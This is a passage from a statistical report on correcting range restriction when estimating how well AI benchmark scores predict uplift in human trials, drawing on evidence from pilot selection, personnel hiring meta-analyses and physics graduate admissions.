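The reverse regression, which predicts benchmark scores from uplift, survives this kind of selection for the same reason that the ordinary one survives selection on scores. Thorndike's Case I uses that fact. If evaluators selected on the outcome but know the spread of the proxy in both groups, then

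R = √[1 − u_x²(1 − r²)]

In the example, u_x is 0.65 and r is 0.37, which gives R = 0.80. The reverse slope is also 0.8, and dividing R² by it recovers the ordinary slope of 0.8. The formula for R takes a square root, which is never negative, so the sign of the correlation has to come from somewhere else.

Evaluators don't know a trial's result before running it, so they can usually select models only on hints of the outcome, such as the results of a red-teaming exercise in which testers try to get dangerous help from a model. This flattens the fitted line less than selecting on the result itself would. But whether a result is published can depend on the result itself. In the survey by Vaccaro and colleagues, the four evaluations without an uplift ratio all found no significant effect. A regression that used only the published ratios would leave out those four results. The omission needn't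 be deliberate, since researchers often report less about null results, but it affects the fitted line just as a deliberate omission would.

### A mix of proxy and outcome

The correlation falls most when evaluators choose models by the total of their score and their signs of danger, so that strength in either can make up for weakness in the other. Every model in the sample then has a high total, so models with lower scores tend to show stronger signs of danger.

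Suppose the proxy and the outcome each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Their sum has variance 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3, and their difference has variance 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. The covariance of any two variables is a quarter of the gap between the variance of their sum and the variance of their difference. Here the covariance is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

If evaluators choose models by the sum and keep the top 16%, the variance of the sum falls to 0.6, assuming normal distributions. The difference keeps its variance of 1 because it is uncorrelated with the sum. The covariance becomes (0.6 − 1)/4 = −0.1, and the variance of the proxy and of the outcome becomes (0.6 + 1)/4 = 0.4. The correlation and the slope are therefore both −0.1/0.4 = −0.25. Better scores now appear to go with less uplift, although the models themselves have not changed. The correlation turns negative when the variance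 of the sum drops below that of the difference, which here means keeping fewer than about 44% of the models.

Case II makes the result worse. The proxy's restriction ratio is √0.4 = 0.63, so the formula changes the correlation from −0.25 to −0.38. It can't change the sign because it only multiplies r by a positive number. Case III does much better if evaluators know the sum. Among the anchors, the sum's variance is a fifth of its unrestricted value, so k is 4, and the proxy and the outcome each have a correlation of 0.612 with the sum. The numerator is −0.25 + 0.375 × 4 = 1.25 and the denominator is 2.5, so the corrected correlation is 0.5.

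Sackett and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated test scores. Keeping the top half on the sum of two tests reduced their correlation from 0.50 to 0.05, and the Case II correction raised it only to 0.07. Two unrelated tests ended up with a correlation of −0.47. The correlation fell most when the two tests had equal weight. It fell from 0.50 to 0.13 when one test counted three times as much as the other, and to 0.25 when one counted ten times as much.

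The same thing happened to Belgian students who had passed an entrance examination for medical and dental school. Their scores on a science test and a cognitive ability test, both part of the total used for admission, correlated at only 0.13. Correcting for selection on the total raised the correlation to 0.46, whereas the direct correction would have given 0.16.

These examples concern two tests. Sackett and colleagues argue that a test and the outcome it predicts can't both influence a hiring decision, because an employer sees job performance only after hiring. AI evaluators can't assume this, because a company can try a model informally for weeks before anyone decides whether to pay for a trial, and those early impressions are a partial view of the outcome.

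A two-step rule distorts the correlation much less. When Sackett and colleagues dropped the lowest quarter of cases on one test and then the lowest third of the remaining cases on the other, the correlation fell only to 0.35, and the Case II correction raised it to 0.48. An evaluator who first requires a minimum benchmark score and then requires some sign of danger would therefore distort the correlation less than one who weighs the two together.

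Ree, Carretta and colleagues showed in 1994, in *Sign changes when correcting range restriction*, that both Case III and Lawley's method can legitimately reverse the sign of a correlation. Carretta and Ree later described an invented psychologist who applies the multivariate correction, sees a negative correlation turn positive and mistakes this correct result for an error. The psychologist then switches to Case II, which makes the correlation more negative.

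There is a correction that doesn't require z. Bryant and Gokhale published it in 1972, and it uses the restriction ratios of both the proxy and the outcome:

R = r u_x u_y + √[(1 − u_x²)(1 − u_y²)]

In the example this gives −0.25 × 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.5, the correct value. Later researchers added an allowance for measurement error and called the result Case V. Dahlke and Wiernik note in *Not Restricted to Selection Research* that researchers often have the restriction ratio for both variables but have had to rely on corrections that use only one. For uplift, though, calculating u_y requires the standard deviation of uplift across the whole reference population, which nobody can know without running trials on the models that evaluators left out. Using the plus sign in front of the square root also means assuming that selection favoured high values of both variables or low values of both.

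All these corrections depend on an honest account of how the models were chosen. An analyst who dislikes a negative correlation can nearly always imagine a selection variable that would turn it positive. Evaluators could prevent this by recording, before each trial, why they chose that model and which ones they passed over.

### What is the reference population of AI models?

Carretta and Ree's rule is to use the group that the conclusions are about as the reference population, so an employer can use its own applicants. A law school checking its admissions test should likewise use its own applicants' scores, since using national norms would probably make the correction too large.

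AI models have no applicant pool. Few of them are independent of one another, because companies reuse their own methods and copy their rivals'. The population of models also changes every year, and even the relation between scores and uplift may drift if new training methods raise one more than the other.

The easiest population to use is every model on a public leaderboard, because the scores are already there and anyone can check the calculation. The weakness is that anyone can add models to the leaderboard. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models with downloadable weights. They warn that the entries are not independent draws, because many are adjusted, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. This makes results look more precise than they are and skews them towards the largest model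 families.

The choice of models sometimes has little effect on the correlation between two tests. *BenchScope* (2026) compared two benchmarks from the same leaderboard, BBH and MMLU-Pro, in seven groups of models. Their rank correlation ranged only from 0.88, among models with at least 30 billion parameters, to 0.97, within the Qwen family. But both benchmarks are sets of written questions, and they are much more alike than a benchmark and a novice's work in a laboratory.

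Counting each family once would stop a popular base model from dominating. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) sorted 148 frontier models into 96 families by the beginning of their names and kept the best-scoring member of each. Its estimate of how many separate dimensions the benchmarks measure fell only from 4.80 to 4.33. However, keeping the best member also selects on scores, and names are a rough guide to ancestry. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) instead built a family tree of 156 models from the similarity of their outputs. Distance in the tree predicted benchmark scores, so related models tend to score alike. The method can also be used on models whose developers don't disclose how they trained them.

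Linguists have the same difficulty, because languages also come in families. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a statistical model that estimates correlations across language families separately from correlations within them. The estimates showed a clear link across families between the kind of affixes a language uses and whether it has prepositions or postpositions, but left unclear whether the link also holds within families. AI evaluators need the same distinction, because a company forecasting the uplift of its next model from its previous ones needs to know the correlation within a family, while a regulator considering a model from an unfamiliar developer needs the one across families.

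Another option is to define the population as recent models, such as those released in the past year. These are the models people are making decisions about, and they share roughly the same training methods, so a single line is more likely to fit them. The population is narrow, which keeps the correction small. But the population has to be redefined every year, and a validity coefficient from 2025 would not be comparable with one from 2026 even if the benchmark worked equally well in both.

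Researchers can also design a set of models instead of looking for a natural population. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compared ways of measuring how persuasive models are, using fifteen models chosen to span a wide range of capability, from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.6-Sol. It follows advice from Perlitz and colleagues to use at least ten models, because correlations from smaller sets vary a lot with which models are included. A designed set is explicit and reproducible, but its correlation applies only to that mix of models, and a designer could raise the correlation by choosing models with a wider range of capability.

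For an inability argument, Carretta and Ree's rule selects the models for which someone would make that argument. Those are mostly new models that score below the frontier, including small ones that people can download and run themselves. Neither the whole leaderboard nor the current frontier matches this group well. An evaluator could define the group as a range of scores, such as every new model between 40 and 80 on the benchmark, and count each set of closely related models once. The corrected correlation would still depend on those limits, but readers would know which models it describes. Some of those models don't exist yet, so the evaluator has to assume that scores and uplift will be related in them as they were in the models already tested.

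## Simulations of the corrections, and very small samples

Nobody can check a corrected correlation between benchmark scores and uplift, because most models have never been through a trial. Researchers can still test the correction formulas on a complete set of cases. They select some of the cases, hide the outcomes of the rest, apply a correction and compare the result with the correlation in the full set. The cases are either computer-generated or real people who all took both tests.

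### When the assumptions hold

Pfaffel, Schober and Spiel (2016), in *A Comparison of Three Approaches to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range*, generated 5,000 data sets of 500 cases each, with normal distributions and true correlations between 0.10 and 0.90. They kept between 10% and 90% of the cases and compared Thorndike's formulas with *multiple imputation*. This method fills in each missing outcome with a regression prediction plus random scatter. It does this 20 times and averages the resulting correlations.

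On average, all the methods came close to the true value. Even with only the top tenth kept, Case II was too low by just 0.03. Single estimates were much less reliable, as the standard deviations of their errors show:

| Share of cases kept | Number kept | Case II, direct selection | Case III, indirect selection | Imputation, indirect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
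| 30% | 150 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 100 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 50 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Under direct selection, imputation was no more precise than Case II, as expected, since both extend the same line and scatter to the missing cases. Under indirect selection, imputation's errors were about a quarter smaller than Case III's.

Pfaffel and colleagues recommend against correcting when selection keeps less than 30% of cases, although they also warn that an uncorrected correlation is more likely to mislead. AI anchors are well outside the range they tested. Keeping the top tenth of a normal distribution gives a u of 0.41, and the 0.3 used in this report's examples would require keeping less than the top 1%.

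The errors are larger when researchers use the wrong formula. Le and Schmidt simulated meta-analyses, each pooling 30 to 100 studies of 70 to 150 people, in which selection was always indirect. Case II underestimated the average true correlation by 36% to 45%. For example, it gave 0.29 when the true value was 0.50. Case IV's error never exceeded 7%, but the simulations were built to satisfy its main assumption about how selection is related to the outcome. *Revisiting Case IV* argues that this assumption is untestable and often hard to meet, and that earlier simulations missed the full extent of the bias. *Correction for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis Revisited* reports that Case V estimates average correlations very accurately, but AI evaluators lack the data Case V needs.

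### When the line bends or the scatter changes

Case II overshoots when the ratio of slope to scatter is larger among the anchors than in the reference population, and undershoots when it is smaller.

Take the anchors from the earlier example, with a slope of 0.8, a scatter of 6 and a corrected correlation of 0.80. Suppose that they all score above the average model, and that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. Trials of these anchors reveal nothing about models below the average, where any of the following could be true:

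| Below the average score | True correlation | After Case II | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same slope, same scatter | 0.80 | 0.80 | None |
| Line is flat | 0.53 | 0.80 | Too high |
| Line is flat and scatter falls from 6 to 2 | 0.62 | 0.80 | Too high |
| Line is twice as steep | 0.88 | 0.80 | Too low |
| Scatter doubles | 0.64 | 0.80 | Too high |
| Scatter halves | 0.86 | 0.80 | Too low |

An outcome with a floor, such as uplift among models too weak to help anyone, resembles the third row. The smaller scatter offsets some of the error from the flat line, but the corrected value is still much too high. Even with no scatter below the average, the true correlation would be only 0.63. This row is probably the most realistic for uplift, so Case II is more likely to overstate a benchmark's correlation with uplift than to understate it.

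When a benchmark is near its ceiling, the corrected correlation can be too high or too low. Suppose that above the average score, an improvement that would once have earned a model one point earns only half a point. Uplift then rises twice as fast per point among the anchors as among weaker models, and Case II gives 0.90 when the true correlation is 0.78. But if the anchors' scores are very close together, random error can account for much of the difference between them. Suppose that evaluators choose models by capability, that the anchors' scores would have a standard deviation of 1.5 points without noise, and that every model's score also includes noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The corrected correlation then falls to 0.71, below the true value of 0.77.

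Held and Foley, in *Explanations for Accuracy of the General Multivariate Formulas*, found an upward error of this kind in the scores of 147,288 applicants to the US Navy. They used a mechanical comprehension test as the outcome because every applicant had taken it, and simulated selection that kept between 10% and 90% of applicants. Applicants were slightly bunched towards the top of one of the two selection scores. When selection used that score alone, the Case II correlation was too high, and the error grew as selection became stricter. The multivariate correction was fairly accurate on the same data. When selection used both scores, Case II was much too low at most levels of selection, while the multivariate correction was too high at the strictest levels.

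Curvature seems to be the more serious problem in practice. Greener and Osburn (1979), in *An empirical study of the accuracy of corrections for restriction in range*, found that Case II was very sensitive to moderate curvature but stayed accurate under quite large differences in scatter. Dunbar (1982), in *Corrections for Sample Selection Bias*, also found the corrections sensitive to curvature, under both direct and indirect selection. *An improved correction for range restricted correlations* (2016) reports that the standard formula can be wrong by as much as 0.2 when selection is moderate or strict. It offers a replacement that allows for a curved line and changing scatter, which was more accurate in its simulations. Holmes (1990), in *The robustness of the usual correction for restriction in range*, derived simple expressions for the corrected correlation under several common violations.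 The 2016 formula and Holmes's expressions could both help an analyst who knows roughly what shape the curve takes, but frontier anchors alone can't show its shape below the frontier.

Whether the correction helps depends partly on how strong the true correlation is. In Greener and Osburn's study, the corrected value was always more accurate than the uncorrected one for true correlations of 0.60 to 0.80, usually more accurate for those of 0.30 to 0.55, and no better for those of 0.10 to 0.25. Evaluators would therefore have to know that a benchmark is good before they could rely on the correction to show it.

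The shape of the data also affects the corrections. Gross and Fleischman used the test scores of 913 schoolchildren to make six data sets, each with a curved relationship, uneven scatter or both. They applied five selection rules to each, from selection on the predictor alone to selection on a second test alone, and kept between 20% and 90% of the children. When the second test was used in selection, the corrected correlation was off by up to 14% with 90% of the children kept. With 70% kept, some errors reached 37%.

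The corrected value still beat the uncorrected one in five of the six data sets, sometimes by a factor of more than three. In the sixth, the line rose steeply at high scores while the scatter shrank, so the slope-to-scatter ratio was much larger among the selected children than among all of them. The correction overshot so far that the uncorrected value was better in nearly every case. Uplift could easily have the same rising curve, since it starts from a floor. Its scatter is more likely to grow with the score than to shrink, at least until the outcome approaches its ceiling, so the overshoot would probably be smaller. However, a trial in which most people with a strong model succeed could combine a steep line among the anchors with results that are already close together.

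### Ten cases or fewer

All of these studies used far more cases than there are AI anchors. The closest published match, *Accuracy of Range Restriction Correction with Multiple Imputation* (Pfaffel and Spiel, 2016), tested imputation on samples of 50 and 100 with 5,000 repetitions per condition. In the most severe condition, only the top 10 of 50 cases had outcomes.

With direct selection and a true correlation of 0.4, the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and random scatter, was 0.51. Always estimating zero, regardless of the data, would give an error of only 0.4. The estimates were also too low by 0.16 on average. With indirect selection, the root-mean-square error fell to 0.31, which is still large for a quantity that has to lie between −1 and 1.

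Comparing the two simulations at the same severity of selection shows the effect of sample size. When direct selection kept the top fifth, the typical error fell from about 0.5 with 10 cases to between 0.3 and 0.4 with 20, and to 0.14 with 100.

The method's reported standard errors were also too small. With 10 of 50 cases and a true correlation of 0.4, the average reported standard error was 0.35, while the estimates varied by about 0.50. Confidence intervals based on them would therefore be too narrow.

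Pfaffel and Spiel also tried keeping only a tenth of the cases, which leaves five from a sample of 50. They abandoned this condition because the procedure often failed to produce a valid estimate. They conclude that it would be "naive" to expect any correction to establish a test's predictive validity from a small number of people.

Yes-or-no outcomes are harder still to correct. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) found imputation more accurate than Thorndike's formulas for such outcomes. However, the small-sample study had to discard any sample without at least three successes and three failures, which ruled out 66% of the samples of 10 when half of all cases would have succeeded and the true correlation was 0.4. Evaluators who classified each model as "gave significant uplift" or "did not" would need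 at least six models to meet that requirement, so five anchors could never be enough. They should keep the measured uplift as a number, even if few participants finish the task, as happened in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

### The interval for five anchors

Suppose that five anchors have a correlation of 0.37 and that u is 0.3. The usual way to put a confidence interval around a correlation is R. A. Fisher's method. Correlations can't go beyond −1 or 1, so their sampling errors are lopsided, and Fisher's transformation makes them roughly symmetrical:

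z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

A correlation of 0.37 becomes a z of 0.39. With five anchors the standard error is 1/√2, or 0.71, so the 95% interval extends 1.39 on either side, from −1.00 to 1.77. Converting these limits back gives correlations of −0.76 and 0.94.

Case II can then correct each limit separately, by dividing its signal-to-noise ratio by u:

| | Lower limit | Estimate | Upper limit |
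|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation among the anchors | −0.76 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | −1.17 | 0.40 | 2.86 |
| Ratio divided by 0.3 | −3.9 | 1.3 | 9.5 |
| Corrected correlation | −0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The corrected interval covers nearly every possible correlation, so these five trials are consistent with a benchmark that predicts uplift almost perfectly or one that ranks the models almost exactly backwards.

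The correction multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by 3.3, including any part of it that is due to chance. If the true correlation were zero and five anchors happened to show 0.10, Case II would raise this to 0.32. An interval that includes zero before the correction will still include it afterwards, so correcting can't make a result statistically significant. An observed correlation of 0.37 would need about 29 anchors to reach significance.

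Two shortcuts make the result look more certain than it is. One applies Fisher's method directly to the corrected correlation of 0.80, which gives an interval from −0.28 to 0.99. This treats the anchors as five models drawn at random from the whole reference population. Pfaffel and Spiel cite a 1993 proof by Mendoza that Fisher's method needs extra terms when applied to corrected correlations.

The other is to use a standard error designed for large samples. Bobko and Rieck published one in 1980 that multiplies the standard error of r by a factor derived from Case II. Here the factor is 0.90, which gives a standard error of 0.39 and a 95% interval from 0.04 to 1.56. The upper limit is impossible, but the lower limit is more likely to mislead because it looks reasonable and appears to rule out a useless benchmark. The factor of 0.90 holds only when r is very close to 0.37, where the corrected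 value is already constrained by its maximum of 1. Five anchors can easily give an r near zero, where the factor would be 3.3.

All of these calculations treat u as known. The anchors' standard deviation adds no error if the analyst uses the same five scores for r and u, because it cancels out. The spread of the reference population does add error, because someone has to estimate or choose it. If u could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5, the corrected estimate could range from 0.89 down to 0.62, before allowing for sampling error.

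Uncertainty about u hardly matters with five anchors, because the interval already covers almost every possible correlation, but it would matter more with better data. A hundred anchors with a correlation of 0.37 and a u of exactly 0.3 would give a corrected interval from 0.54 to 0.90. Allowing u to vary between 0.2 and 0.5 would widen the interval to 0.36 to 0.95, and more trials of frontier models would not remove the extra width.

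The n in Fisher's formula is the number of models, so adding participants to a trial does not increase it, although it does make the estimate of that model's uplift more precise. With 75 people per group and success rates of 20% and 30%, chance differences between participants alone give the measured uplift a standard error of 7 percentage points. If half of the residual variance in the example came from this source, and trials with unlimited participants removed all of it, the expected correlation among the anchors would rise from 0.37 to 0.49. The corrected interval for five anchors would still run from −0.95 to almost 1.

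Analysts who pool participants across trials can accidentally hide how small the sample is. Five trials with 150 people each provide 750 rows of data, and standard software treats those rows as independent unless the analyst specifies otherwise. But everyone who used the same model shares its benchmark score and any of its traits that the benchmark doesn't measure, so there are still only five cases for estimating how benchmark scores relate to trial results.

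### Real data and invented data

A simulation can show how a correction behaves when its assumptions hold, and how large its error is when they fail in a particular way. Johnson, Deary and Bouchard (2017) argue in *Have standard formulas correcting correlations for range restriction been adequately tested?* that researchers have mostly chosen convenient assumptions for their simulations, such as direct selection and normal distributions. Even a 1980 study by Greener and Osburn, which tried six non-normal shapes for the selection variable, kept the outcome normal.

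Johnson and colleagues had an unusual chance to test the corrections on real data. Their full sample was 1,208 Scottish children born in 1936, chosen by birthday, so it represented the whole country well. Some took part in another study at age 77. Johnson and colleagues knew the correlations among the childhood measures for the full sample, so they could check whether the formulas recovered those correlations from the later volunteers alone.

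The formulas did not recover them well, and their errors differed between two highly correlated cognitive tests. Johnson and colleagues attributed this to small departures from a normal distribution that would not usually cause concern. They then simulated selection on 42 ability tests from a twin study and got very similar results.

Benchmark scores and uplift are probably less well behaved than these tests, because benchmark scores have a ceiling and uplift has a floor. An evaluator could simulate five anchors with both features and measure how far the corrected correlation is from the true one. The evaluator would have to choose the score at which models start to help novices and how steeply uplift rises from there, and only trials of weaker models can supply those numbers.

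## Field evidence from hiring and university admissions

The surest way to measure how range restriction affects a test is to accept every applicant, whatever their score, and see how they perform. Employers hardly ever do this, because it means hiring people they expect to fail. The US Army Air Forces did it once, during the Second World War. Most other evidence comes from employers and universities that have no performance data for the people they rejected, and researchers disagree about how to correct for the missing data.

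### The wartime pilots

Air Forces psychologists combined aptitude tests into a score from 1 to 9, called the pilot *stanine*. By the end of the war, an applicant needed at least a 7 and a pass in a separate qualifying examination. In 1943 the psychologists proposed sending about a thousand applicants into training regardless of either result. Some officers thought it unwise to run a study that might reveal serious weaknesses in a system that seemed to work. The study went ahead, and 265 of the 1,143 men who started training (23%) qualified as pilots.

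Thorndike (1947), in *Problems and Techniques*, gives the correlations between test scores and success in training for 1,036 men, and for the 136 of them who would have met the standards in force at the end of the war:

| | All 1,036 men | The 136 who would have qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot stanine | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| General information | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Instrument comprehension | 0.45 | 0.27 |
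| Mechanical principles | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Complex coordination | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| Arithmetic reasoning | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Finger dexterity | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Among the 136 men, the test of physical coordination looks useless and arithmetic looks like one of the better tests. In the full group, coordination predicts success much better than arithmetic does. *Pilot Selection Methods* (Carretta and Ree, 2000) quotes the same results from Thorndike's 1949 book and concludes that anyone with only the restricted figures would have chosen the wrong tests.

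Milder selection had a much smaller effect. Excluding only the men who failed the qualifying examination, about half the group, lowered the stanine's correlation with success in early training by about 0.05.

Thorndike uses these figures to show how large the distortion can be, but they also allow a rough test of the correction. If the 136 men were the top 13% of a normal distribution of stanines, u would be 0.43. Case II would then raise the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, less than halfway to the true 0.64. The 95% interval would run from 0.03 to 0.64, with the true value at its upper limit.

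Part of the shortfall is probably chance, since Thorndike warns that 136 men are too few for stable results. Part may arise because the formula assumes a continuous outcome, while trainees either graduated or did not. His colleagues found that the formula gave values up to 20% too low in artificial data with a yes-or-no outcome. The men also had to pass two tests rather than one.

The correction was more consistent in a much larger sample of 20 ordinary classes, totalling about 137,000 pilot trainees. The median correlation between stanine and graduation across these classes was 0.41 before correction and 0.52 after it. A different method, which fits a line to the graduation rates at each stanine, gave 0.50. This agreement is encouraging, but both methods assume that stanines are normally distributed, so they could share an error. Thorndike also suspected that his team had assumed too large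 a spread of stanines among applicants, which would make the corrected correlations too high.

He also worried that the schools did not fail people for the same reasons in strong and weak classes, as a correction assumes. No formula addresses this problem. As the Air Forces sent better applicants, the schools were still under pressure to fail a fixed share, and factors other than flying ability seemed to increasingly affect who failed. If so, the stanine really did predict less well in strong classes, and correcting for the narrow range would not show how well it predicted in weaker ones.

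### One value of u for hundreds of studies

To correct a correlation for range restriction, an employer needs the spread of test scores among both the people it hired and everyone who applied. Most published studies report only the spread among hires. Often the researchers tested current employees and had no applicant scores to report. Psychologists call this a *concurrent* study, whereas a *predictive* study tests applicants and follows them up later.

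Most such studies lack the data to calculate u, so researchers who pool them in a meta-analysis calculate it for the few that allow it, then apply the average and variance of those values to every study. These values are called an *artifact distribution*. For example, a 2003 meta-analysis of cognitive ability tests in Europe covered 120 studies and had a value of u for 20 of them, averaging 0.62. The average correlation with job performance was 0.29. Correcting for noise in the performance ratings raised it to 0.40, and then correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.62.

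In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that psychologists had been overcorrecting for range restriction for decades. They accept the formulas but object that the studies with a known u are not typical of the rest. A study of applicants can supply a value of u, but the employer may have used the test itself to decide whom to hire, which narrows the range of scores a lot. Current employees were usually hired on another basis, such as an interview, which narrows their test scores only indirectly. In the European meta-analysis, 78% of the studies tested current employees, but the correction treated their scores as if they were as strongly restricted as those in the other studies.

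Sackett and colleagues calculated how much an earlier selection method would narrow the scores on a new test. If the two correlate at 0.50 and the employer hired the top 30% on the old method, u for the new test is still 0.90. Measurement error in the new test brings u even closer to 1. They found no correlation much above 0.50 between different kinds of selection method, so they concluded that restriction among current employees is usually slight.

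They also criticise two ways of guessing u. Some researchers calculate it from the share of applicants an employer hires, which assumes that the employer considered only the test. At 174 American colleges, which made offers to an average of 62% of applicants, this method would give a u of 0.65 for SAT scores. The real average, calculated from the scores of applicants and enrolled students, was 0.83. Colleges also consider grades and other things, and some applicants turn down their offers.

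Others have assumed a value for range restriction. One meta-analysis of interviews assumed that every employer in its studies of current staff had originally hired only 5% of applicants. The restriction measured in its studies of applicants implied that employers had hired about half.

### What happened to the estimates

For a quarter of a century, the standard reference on hiring tests was a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which gave cognitive ability tests and structured interviews the same validity, 0.51. A structured interview asks every candidate the same planned questions and scores the answers by fixed rules. The first three columns below show how the 1998 figures came about, and the last gives the revised estimates:

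| | Observed correlation | Corrected for noise in job ratings | Also corrected for range restriction | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Structured interviews | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

For cognitive ability, dropping the range correction accounts for 0.15 of the 0.20 fall. The remaining 0.05 comes from the choice of studies. The 1998 figure covers only jobs of medium complexity, while Sackett and colleagues covered all jobs and included a later set of American studies with lower correlations and two European meta-analyses. For interviews, dropping the range correction lowered the estimate to 0.37, and pooling other evidence raised it to 0.42.

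Structured interviews therefore became the best single predictor, and cognitive ability tests no longer stood out. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds that employers who combine several methods lose little predictive validity. Across all combinations of five common methods, the average validity was 0.51 with the old figures and 0.47 with the new ones. The paper also lists a later estimate of only 0.23 for cognitive ability.

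They report that many practitioners were relieved, because their own studies had never matched the high published values. Their results are weak evidence for the lower estimates. Companies usually study people they have already hired, so range restriction would lower their results even if the old estimates were correct.

### The case for correcting anyway

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, dispute the claim that range restriction matters little in studies of current employees. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, argue that leaving correlations uncorrected means assuming that u is 1 in every study of current employees and for every kind of test. They cite average u values of about 0.70 for cognitive ability tests and above 0.90 for personality tests. A blanket rule against correcting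 would therefore distort results for cognitive tests more than for personality tests.

The best evidence from Oh and colleagues is that two large meta-analyses they cite found roughly equal correlations in studies of applicants and studies of current employees. If the applicant studies had much stronger restriction, their uncorrected correlations should be clearly lower. With a true correlation of 0.50, a u of 0.62 would give 0.34 and a u of 0.95 would give 0.48. The similar correlations suggest that both kinds of study have a similar amount of restriction, although the studies differ in other ways that could hide a gap. For example, current employees may not try as hard on a test when their job doesn't depend on it.

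They also doubt that a new test will usually correlate at 0.50 or less with whatever the employer used before. Employers increasingly compare new versions of old tests, or combine several tests into one score, and in those cases the correlation could be much higher. Where applicant data are missing, they recommend using national figures for the spread of scores among job applicants, reduced because applicants to any one job are more alike. An earlier study that Sackett co-wrote put this reduction at about 10%.

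Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argues that an employer can select on ability without giving a test. Employers look at education and interviews, which are both related to cognitive ability, and people tend to move into jobs that suit their abilities. This persuasively explains why employees in one job resemble one another, but some of this sorting happens before anyone applies, so applicants also resemble one another. If a correction for range restriction is meant to show how well a test would work on those applicants, it shouldn't undo that part of the sorting.

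Other critics argue that deliberately low estimates are still biased and might push employers towards newer methods with much less evidence behind them.

Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) reply in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that they do favour correcting when the necessary information exists. Meta-analyses usually lack that information because the original studies often don't report how the employees got their jobs. Sackett and colleagues accept that restriction would be strong in the situations their critics describe, but consider those situations uncommon. When u is unknown and probably close to 1, they prefer a small underestimate to a possibly large overestimate. SIOP, the field's professional society, summarised this advice as "when in doubt, don't correct".

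The argument is easier to judge with numbers. Hunter's 1983 analysis, the source of the 0.51 for cognitive ability, used studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a test from the US Employment Service. In these studies, employers did not use the test scores to hire anyone. Hunter knew how widely scores varied among the workers in each study but had no applicant data, so he estimated the applicants' spread by pooling workers from all the jobs. Starting from his correlation of 0.36, which already allows for noise in the ratings, Case II gives:

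| What the analyst assumes about applicants | u | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| They vary no more than the people hired | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Employers used strict selection by another method, the most restriction Sackett and colleagues find plausible | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| They vary 10% less than the pooled workers | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| They vary as much as the pooled workers | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The choice of applicant pool alone moves the answer from 0.36 to 0.50, and none of these values comes from the applicants themselves. (Hunter's published figure of 0.51 differs slightly because of rounding.)

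For this test, the evidence favours the top two rows of the table, where the correction is small or absent. Sackett and colleagues cite a later set of 264 studies, run in the same way, with a u of 0.94. They also calculate that u could be 0.67 only if nearly all the employers had selected very strictly on something almost identical to the test. The critics are right that this does not establish a value for every test and employer. But for hiring tests in general, the lack of a gap between the two kinds of study is still hard to reconcile with the claim that only one of them has much restriction.

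### Physics graduate admissions

Measuring applicants' scores would not be enough to solve universities' version of this problem. In a 2019 paper in *Science Advances*, Miller and colleagues analysed roughly one in eight of the physics doctoral students at American universities from 2000 to 2010 to see whether undergraduate grades and scores on the GRE, the graduate admissions test, predicted who would finish. Grades were a significant predictor in all four of their models, the GRE's mathematics section in two, and the GRE physics test in none. They concluded that the usual admissions criteria predict completion less well than admissions committees suppose.

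Michael Weissman, a physicist, published a critical comment in the same journal in 2020. He argued that admission had narrowed the range of scores, and that scores on the tests were so strongly correlated that the models could not estimate their separate effects precisely. A nonsignificant result under those conditions doesn't show that a test has no predictive value. He also objected to comparing students within groups of similarly ranked departments, because a student's scores affect which department admits them. Miller and colleagues published a reply defending their analysis.

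An invented example illustrates Weissman's objection about departments. Suppose test scores and research promise are unrelated among applicants, and each has a correlation of 0.40 with finishing the degree, treated as a continuous measure of success. A department adds the two and admits the top 16%. Anyone it admits with a modest score must have unusual research promise, while someone with a very high score can get in with much less. Among its students, the correlation between test scores and success falls to 0.12.

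Case II can't correct this, because the spread of test scores among admitted students is still 77% of the spread among applicants. The formula raises the correlation only from 0.12 to 0.15. A regression that included both test scores and research promise would recover the right slope for each. But real admissions committees also consider recommendation letters and research experience, which a data set of grades and test scores leaves out.

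This shows that a good test and a poor one could produce much the same results among admitted students, but it doesn't prove that the physics test is a good predictor. To tell a good test from a poor one, researchers would need results for students whom departments admitted regardless of their applications, and physics has no equivalent of the pilot study.

AI evaluators face the same difficulty when they run trials only on companies' flagship models, because companies choose flagships for several strengths at once.

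### Do AI anchor studies meet the conditions?

Corrections for range restriction in hiring have worked best when researchers knew how people were selected and had measured the applicants. Researchers also needed enough cases and a way to check that the relationship between test and outcome was linear. AI anchor studies only partly meet these conditions.

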